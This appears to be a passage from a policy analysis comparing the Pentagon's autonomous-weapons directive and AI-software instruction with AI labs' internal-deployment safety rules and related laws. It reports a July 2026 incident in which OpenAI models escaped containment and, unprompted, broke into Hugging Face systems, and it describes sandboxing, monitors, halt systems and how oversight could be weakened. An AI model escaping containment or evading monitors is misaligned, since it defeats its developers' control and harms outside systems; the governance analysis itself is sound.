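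These definitions overlap because "can" refers to what a weapon is able to do and "is intended" refers to how people plan to use it. A drone that could choose its own targets arguably meets both definitions if its operators plan to choose the targets themselves. Other passages of the directive resolve the overlap by intended use. Classification can also depend on tactics. A "fire and forget" missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it so that its sensor will probably see only the chosen target.

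A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The directive expressly excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank, so a category like "any armored vehicle" is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that the examples only imply this limit. The article also gives an example that the directive's text does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the formation, but it's unclear whether that selection still covers each tank separately.

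The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber operations or any system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the department revised the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that he believed the 2012 version had excluded them too. The exclusion of non-weapons probably matters more now, because it appears to leave out software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to a headquarters. An officer could rely on such software to decide what to strike, then fire an ordinary guided missile without going through the directive's senior review.

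### The belief that a person must be in the loop

Many people, including some who work for the department, think Directive 3000.09 requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack beforehand. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

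The directive contains neither that phrase nor that requirement. It defines a class of weapons that attack without further input from an operator and sets out how to get one approved. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. They can exercise that judgment well before the shot, for example by deciding to launch the weapon, limiting where and how long it may search, and choosing what kind of object it may attack. In the terms used earlier, this is action within limits, whereas having a human in the loop is an approval arrangement.

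The official may have been describing current practice correctly. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it adds that the department has never directly said it has none. It also claims that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorise such weapons. The directive does not support a conclusion either way, because it sets out an approval procedure and does not list the weapons that have passed. If operators do approve every attack today, the department could end that practice for a given weapon with a few signatures, without amending the directive.

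### An imagined drone, from proposal to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone to destroy mobile air-defence radars. This example is invented, but it follows the steps in the directive. In one mode, the operator picks each target on a screen. In the other, the operator marks out a square ten kilometres on each side and sets a 40-minute limit, and the drone attacks any radar of a listed model that it finds there.

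The Army first has to work out whether the drone needs senior review. A model of radar is a type of target, so the second mode is autonomous, and the harmless-looking first mode does not change that, since the review covers weapons with both kinds of mode. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, by firing at objects such as incoming missiles in attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise;
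- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The drone searches for its targets and blows them up, so none of these exemptions applies. If the Army were unsure, it could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials from the offices concerned, but it wouldn't have to. If the Army had concluded that the drone was exempt, acquisition rules should have required it to document that finding before development and again before fielding.

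The first review comes before formal development, which in a smaller programme starts after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and resists tampering. They also check that the weapon will keep each attack within the intended time and area and, if it can't, will break off the attack or ask the operator. The review also covers the testing plans, consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review. For this drone, they might ask what happens if the 40 minutes run out while it is diving at a radar.

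Engineers must then test the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which here might mean decoys and jamming, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly. After the initial operational tests, any change to the software requires new tests to check that safety features still work. The directive requires the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no maximum error rate. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

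Much of this work depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then have a third of the money to test a growing number of weapons, leaving it short of resources for each one, much like the code reviewers with two minutes per change.

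Before fielding, the drone goes through a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers now look at results instead of plans. They check that trained soldiers understand the controls and can switch functions on and off, that someone is monitoring for changes in how and where units use the drone, and that the legal review is complete. Fielding means any operational use, so the Army can't avoid this review by giving a few drones to a combat unit and calling them prototypes.

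Once the drone is approved, commanders must use it in a way that fits its tests and approval. To add supply trucks to the target list later, the Army would need both reviews again if the change differed "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for waivers or require anyone to tell Congress about them. A waiver could get a weapon to soldiers sooner, but the separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply.

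### What changed in 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages in 2012 to 24 in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Most of the additions help officials navigate the process, including a working group that can advise on senior review and a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs it. The new version also incorporates the ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense adopted in 2020. One of them calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

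Some of the approvers also changed. The Department of Defense (2012) required approval from the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That under secretary's post has since been split in two, and each of the two new officials handles one review. The vice chairman has replaced the chairman.

Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change", and the evidence supports him. The directive still defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, still set appropriate human judgment as the standard, and still required approval in two stages. Garamone's official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), also said that the core had not changed. The reasons for the update were partly routine. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon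 Systems'* cites internal requirements to reissue directives within fixed periods, as well as ten years of change in the department and the world.

Even a minor revision of the text can matter a good deal in practice. A programme manager who does not know whether a rule applies may avoid the technology, or may privately decide that the rule does not cover their weapon. A flow chart and an office to contact make both less likely. It is hard to know whether they had that effect here, because the directive does not require the department to publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved or refused.

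### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update fell on 3 September.

The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, AI that people can monitor and correct, and commanders who remain accountable. An official could cite these requirements to defend either a shorter senior review or a stricter one. The memorandum never mentions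 human judgment over the use of force, which is the directive's central standard.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there are no known reports of a revised directive. The department may have completed one without announcing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Until a new text appears, outsiders have only the 2023 version. They can't sue over the delay because the memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

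*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It would have "service-like authorities" and an initial capability by October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, training operators and submitting systems for review. If the new command is going to build and field its own drones, a revised directive will need to specify whether it has those duties too.

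Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a hurried revision would weaken the safeguards. In a letter of 12 June to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) posed six questions and requested answers within two weeks. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, how the department would protect civilians in host countries, and whether it was briefing allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Two questions concerned sabotage, since an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people, and the host government might then close its bases to American forces. Last, he asked who was responsible for analysing civilian harm and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to that work. A week later he told NOTUS that he had not received a reply, though his deadline had not passed.

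Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that Congress was the right place to secure the human role. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, doubted that any policy could keep up, because new inventions would make it outdated within six months.

### Proposals to put the safeguards into law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. A deputy secretary could then no longer change those rules without an act of Congress. Liang reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would codify the existing review process. It also adds features that an inspector could check. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and the system must record the data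 and logic it used to select targets. The department would also have to keep a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Other bills were stricter. A March bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would forbid the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). According to Gizmodo, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action an autonomous weapon takes and would protect whistleblowers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Slotkin's and Schiff's bills would, in different ways, require the human approval that many people believe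 is already mandatory. The committee's text was looser and largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text into the draft, which may partly explain why it was looser.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, leaves more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update its directive while considering many of the same issues. In July a bipartisan pair of House members proposed writing human oversight into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate language would pass the full Congress. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include safeguards in the bill.

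A law would not necessarily constrain the Pentagon. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that national security laws often contain waivers, and that Congress should have to vote before the military uses the most dangerous systems. Another critic asked what penalty a soldier would face for breaking such a law. The White House set tighter limits on waivers in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, a provision that followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI lab Anthropic. Any exception is limited to one year and requires a report within 30 days. The Pentagon's directive has no comparable limits on a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review.

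### Whether a loose standard can bind anyone

In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said American officials had deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

There's a good case for this. A warship under attack from twenty missiles can't wait for a sailor to approve each interception. If a rule required approval, either the ship would be sunk or the crew would learn to ignore the rule. The same crew has time to think before firing on an unidentified boat. One fixed level of control would be wrong for at least one of these situations, and a rule that listed every situation would soon be out of date.

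The drawback is that almost nobody can break the standard. One commander could send a drone to hunt for 40 minutes and another for four days, and both could say they exercised appropriate judgment when they launched it. The Army's definition of mission command has the same weakness.

The senior review can partly fix this, because officials can turn a loose standard into definite limits for one weapon. If they approve the imagined drone for use against listed radars, inside a marked area, for 40 minutes, a commander who lets it roam for two hours has broken a limit that anyone with access to the file can check. The loose standard is then useful, because reviewers can set different limits for a ship's defences and a hunting drone. But the directive does not specify how exact an approval must be, and approving the drone in general terms would add very little.

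The bigger problem is that some weapons never reach the reviewers. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones. Just Security reports that when the company's Lattice software links these drones, they can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to strike. Just Security concludes that the drone could be autonomous but that the military reportedly runs it as semi-autonomous. If semi-autonomous use is the only intended use, the drone falls under the first exemption and needs no senior review.

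This is sensible up to a point. If capability alone triggered a review, senior officials would have to examine any weapon whose software might act alone after a small change, and they would soon be approving weapons without reading the paperwork. An operator who actually decides on each strike is also a stronger safeguard than approval from three officials in Washington.

But the classification depends on what keeps the operator in charge. If the software will not release the weapon without the operator's consent, removing that step means altering the program, which takes engineers and leaves traces. If the step exists only in a unit's procedures, a commander whose radio links have been jammed could drop it within hours. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption without specific approval, but compliance would then depend on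 the commander, who would have the strongest reason to disobey. Dropping the step would also be unusually risky, because the testers had probably concentrated on the mode that the Army intended to use, and the other mode would get its first proper trial in combat.

Such a change could be hard to detect afterwards. According to a 2021 United Nations report, Libyan government forces may have used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, autonomously, and analysts are still arguing about whether they did. The drone's manufacturer, STM, disputes that it acted alone and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. Good records of what the drone's software did and what its operator ordered could have settled the matter. The Senate draft's requirement to record target selection is therefore more useful than another attempt to define "appropriate". An inspector could use the records to compare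 how a unit classified a weapon with how the unit used it.

### The 2026 instruction on AI-written software

The Pentagon's rules for software contain the kind of human approval requirement that people wrongly attribute to its weapons directive. On 31 August 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a 37-page instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

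The instruction encourages using AI to automate software development and does not require a person to write the code. It treats AI output as "unverified input", which must go through the same types of review and security testing as handwritten code. Before the code enters a codebase, reviewers must check it for vulnerabilities, safety problems, logical errors, subtle bugs and possible breaches of copyright or licences. Developers remain "fully accountable" for the result. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Staff may not put non-public code into AI services outside the department's systems or without its approval.

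| | Weapons directive (2023) | Software instruction (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A weapon, before development and again before fielding | Each AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions |
| Who approves | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | A human reviewer |
| What they check | Design, test plans and results, training, controls, legality | Vulnerabilities, safety, logic, licences |
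| What AI may do without asking | Select and attack targets, if the weapon has approval to do so | Write and modify code, which must pass review before use |
| Who is responsible afterwards | Commanders and operators | Developers and their teams |

The difference is easier to accept than it first looks, because a programmer can usually wait an hour for a colleague to read a change before the software does anything, whereas an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Programmers also already review each other's code, while drone crews have no similar routine to extend to weapons that pick their own targets.

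Even so, the instruction could end up being followed only on paper, in the same ways as the invented software company's rule. The passages Harper quotes require review of all AI-generated code but require a human reviewer only for critical changes, so teams could leave much of the remaining work to automated tools. A team behind schedule has a reason to decide that a change is not safety-critical, just as the Army has a reason to decide that a drone is only semi-autonomous. The instruction does require training for "appropriate members" of development teams, including on common flaws in AI-generated code, which should help reviewers who have time to use it.

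Both sets of rules may apply to a single weapon. Suppose that, a year after fielding, a programmer asks an AI tool to improve how the Army's drone recognises radars. If the team counts the change as safety-critical, a person has to approve it before it enters the code. The directive then calls for new tests, and for two new senior reviews if the altered algorithm differs substantially from the one the officials approved. These reviews suit a weapon that changes every few years, but AI tools make it easy to produce such changes every week. The Army will therefore be under pressure to treat each week's change as too small to need the reviews, even if the changes add up to software very different from the version that passed.

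## AI labs' rules for using their own models

AI labs change their models often, and their own employees are usually the first to use each new one. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

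### Why staff use needs its own rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal deployment differs from selling access to customers. A lab may give its researchers a "helpful-only" version of a model, designed to comply with any request. Unlike customers talking to a chatbot, employees can sometimes rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, and let it read the company's code or start training runs.

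Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reported that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's code and has described Claude as playing an active role in designing its successor. A flaw that an agent introduces into training software could therefore carry over into models the lab sells a year later.

When a released model misbehaves, users complain, and researchers and journalists investigate. Internal use produces no such signals, so governments mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit protocols and results before and during testing.

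Internal use can reveal faults that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it withdrew access until it had built new safeguards. If OpenAI had gone straight from those tests to release, customers would have encountered the failures first. It therefore makes more sense to limit what a new model can reach and watch it closely while few people are using it than to ban staff use until every test is finished.

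### OpenAI's thresholds and its advisory group

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. The company last announced a major update to the framework in April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability it tracks. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

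The Critical threshold matters more for internal use because it applies while only employees can use the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach this threshold, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for "AI self-improvement", a risk that comes largely from labs using models in their own research.

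At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads two reports on each such model, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges what risk remains and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe to deploy. The leaders can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The 2025 update also weakened the policy. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had allowed itself to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. One argument for this is that a company's restraint protects the public less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That argument is weaker for internal use, because a rival's release does not make OpenAI's own agents safer inside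 the company's network.

### From training to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, deals more directly with daily practice. It followed an incident in July, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* summarises. During internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

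The November document divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes each stage in detail.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. Models train without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox (a restricted software environment) limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. Monitors check everything frontier models produce. If one detects that a model has reached the internet, software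 automatically pauses the job and calls the security staff, so the first decision to stop is also delegated to a machine.

People can stop research jobs through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers are working to eliminate this delay, which comes from a stored copy of the permission check. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

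A large team of agents can still do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem in fluid dynamics. If a job of that size ran for 35 seconds after the order to halt, its agents would together do about 97 hours of work. Deciding to give the order can take longer than the halt itself. In September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, staff took about two and a half hours to stop a job that monitors had flagged.

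OpenAI also wants a written safety case for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. For a training run, it might begin by claiming that no agent can reach the internet, then describe each barrier, report attempts to breach the barriers, and explain what would happen if two failed together. A reviewer could challenge any step of this argument more easily than a general assurance that the company has taken precautions.

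The halt system is already part of the software, but OpenAI has not yet made safety cases a settled requirement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify them.

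Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's programming tool, to see how the new model would have acted. Reviewers also consider how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes out a plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything down.

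Once a model passes, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Monitoring continues, with special attention to agents that copy data out of the company or send secrets without permission.

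OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that checks an agent's actions and refers potentially dangerous ones to the user. The agent carries out all other actions unattended. This arrangement combines user approval with action within limits, and software determines which applies to each action.

OpenAI found with its long-running model that checking actions one at a time could miss a problem, because each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The company therefore added a monitor that examines everything an agent has done in a session and can pause it. The user then reviews the alert and may let the work continue if it seems to be a false alarm.

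Both safeguards leave the decision to the employee who gave the agent the task. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, because that person knows best what the agent was supposed to do. But they also want the task finished, and after many false alarms they may dismiss the next alert without reading it. Under the invented software company's rule, by contrast, a reviewer could reject somebody else's work. Sending each alert to a second person as well would be slower, but that person would have less reason to dismiss it.

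Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI runs further tests, including outside testing of its most capable models, and examines the alerts raised during staff use. EconoTimes reports that the company held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. After an incident at any stage, employees can propose telling the public about it, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

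### Anthropic's move from pausing to reporting

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Later versions loosened the details. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that the next version extended the interval to six months. The company explained that rushed tests tend to underestimate a model. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for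 a state. This change is directly relevant to internal use, where employees have the most access.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the old structure with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the company's deployed models. Version 3.1, released in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. A company always has that freedom, so restating it gives outsiders much less to rely on than the original promise did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility.

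Anthropic had some reason to doubt fixed thresholds. Earlier in February it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the threshold did not require one. When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a full account of the risk is more informative than a yes or no. But a report does not commit the company to act on its findings, as the promise to pause did.

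Some later changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and its approval has been required for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also gave employees more channels for reporting breaches and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest found, took effect on 8 July. It has separate sections on the timing, publication and external review of Risk Reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

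The policy's section headings do not mention agents' permissions, logs or an emergency halt. In October 2024, Anthropic discussed some of these controls in plans it described as non-binding. The plans included compulsory code review for production software, central logs with automatic alerts, and temporary access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only with another employee's approval. Anthropic's engineers may well face strict limits on what an agent can do, but outsiders could not establish this from the headings or the plans.

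### Google DeepMind's distinction between staff and customers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took effect in April 2026. It is organised around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The update introduced Tracked Capability Levels to identify significant risks earlier.

Google's safeguards for internal use depend on the kind of danger a model poses. If a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it outside the company, but not before giving it to staff. If the danger comes from the model's ability to do AI research, or from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment". Google must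 protect the model's weights against theft in both cases.

The distinction makes sense for misuse, since a company knows its employees and can watch them, whereas a public service may have millions of anonymous users. But the July incident at OpenAI involved a model with hacking ability and no malicious user. Google's framework would require safeguards for internal use of a similar model only if the model had also reached one of the levels for AI research and misalignment and Google classed the use as high-risk.

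The timing of Google's assessments also favours internal use. The company fully assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before the first external deployment, so employees may already have used the model for some time. It does run smaller tests earlier, and it can treat a sudden jump in how much its researchers get done with AI as a sign that the model is close to the research threshold.

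Google expanded oversight of internal deployments in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section thin and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

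Other AI companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares those of twelve companies. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that the policies look alike, regardless of what the companies' engineers do.

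### What the law requires about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted by METR. A company that ignores its own published framework may therefore be breaking the law, which gives outsiders leverage they did not have when such policies were purely voluntary.

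A company still decides most of what its framework contains, and it has a new reason to promise less. OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets specific legal duties in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Separating them makes it easier to see what the law requires, but it probably also makes it harder for a regulator to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

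New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, resembles the Californian law. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act and from a Code of Practice that explains how companies that sign it can comply. The table follows Kwon and Casper's analysis of the rules as of January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
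|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it leaves terms such as "extensively" undefined | Yes, with the same undefined terms, and only in New York | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular reports | Summary of internal use every quarter, and a yearly review of the framework | The same | A general safety framework, with a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
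| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any point in the model's life |
| Help for regulators | Protection for some whistleblowers | A register of developers | Reassessment after a "material" change, as judged by the company |

Kwon and Casper find gaps in all of these laws, some of which concern scope. If a duty applies only when a company uses a model "extensively", it's unclear whether that means ten researchers who run it all day or a thousand employees who each try it once. The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption is narrow as written, but the same agent may run an experiment and then repair the company's payment software.

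The timing of disclosures leaves another gap. Customer products have numbered versions, but engineers may retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Neither American law defines which changes require a company to update its disclosures between reports. Because summaries are due quarterly, a model could be used internally for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, and reach the public before the next summary was due.

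Regulators also lack information of their own. Under California's and New York's laws, they receive summaries but not the test data behind them, and neither law provides for independent verification. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because officials need to know what a company is running before they can ask useful questions about it. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and model weights, but they could enforce it only after a company released a system externally.

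### What companies could disclose

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single type of risk report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A developer would write a new report whenever it gave staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would have to argue that using the model was safe. The report would usually cover only the most capable or dangerous internal model, which would keep the work manageable. Requiring a report when staff start using a model would also fill much of the gap between quarterly summaries.

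The proposal separates information for the public from information that only regulators should see. Information about insider threats, for example, would mostly go to regulators in confidence, because a public description of which employees can bypass a monitor would help a thief, and perhaps also a model that had learned to look for such weaknesses. Commercial secrets raise a similar problem, though companies could cite security or commercial secrecy to withhold information that was merely embarrassing.

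An outsider judging how a lab uses its own models needs to know what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. Labs already publish a fair amount about capabilities when they release a model, but the daily use of agents is harder to see. A lab could help by reporting how many actions its agents take each day without approval, how many its software refers to a person, and how often that person refuses. If the refusal rate were near zero, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. The lab could also report how many employees are exempt from the usual checks and how long those exemptions last.

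Companies would still be reporting on themselves under the proposed format. A regulator could notice omissions more easily by comparing the same entry across several labs, but an inspector would need access to the logs to check whether an entry was true.

### How the labs' rules compare with Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the labs' policies both make an organisation stop and review a system before giving it more freedom.

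| | Directive 3000.09 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plans for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | A High or Critical capability, or a move to the next stage | Risk Reports on deployed models, alongside capability thresholds | A capability level, with the main assessment before external release |
| Decision-maker | Three senior officials at each review | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The company, with outside review if the trust requests it | Internal governance bodies |
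| Exceptions | Four exempt groups of weapons, and waivers for urgent military need | Possible changes if a rival releases a high-risk system | Separate commitments that depend on competitors | No misuse safeguards required for staff use |
| Who can change the rule | The department's leaders, or the president by order | The company | The company | The company |

The directive's trigger depends mainly on how people intend to use a weapon, whereas the labs try to measure what a model can do. Measuring capability is more useful when a system does something nobody planned, as OpenAI's models did in July. But the measurements are uncertain, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, and a company under pressure can interpret them in its own favour. The Army can do much the same by describing a drone as semi-autonomous. OpenAI's review before staff use avoids part of this problem, because anyone with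 access to the records can check when a model was given access to the company's source code.

The Army and the AI labs differ more in who makes the decision. When the Army proposes a weapon, officials outside the Army have to approve it, and they don't lose a product if they refuse. At a lab, the executives who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust are meant to provide some independence, but the committee oversees decisions executives have already made, and the trust's new powers concern the review of reports.

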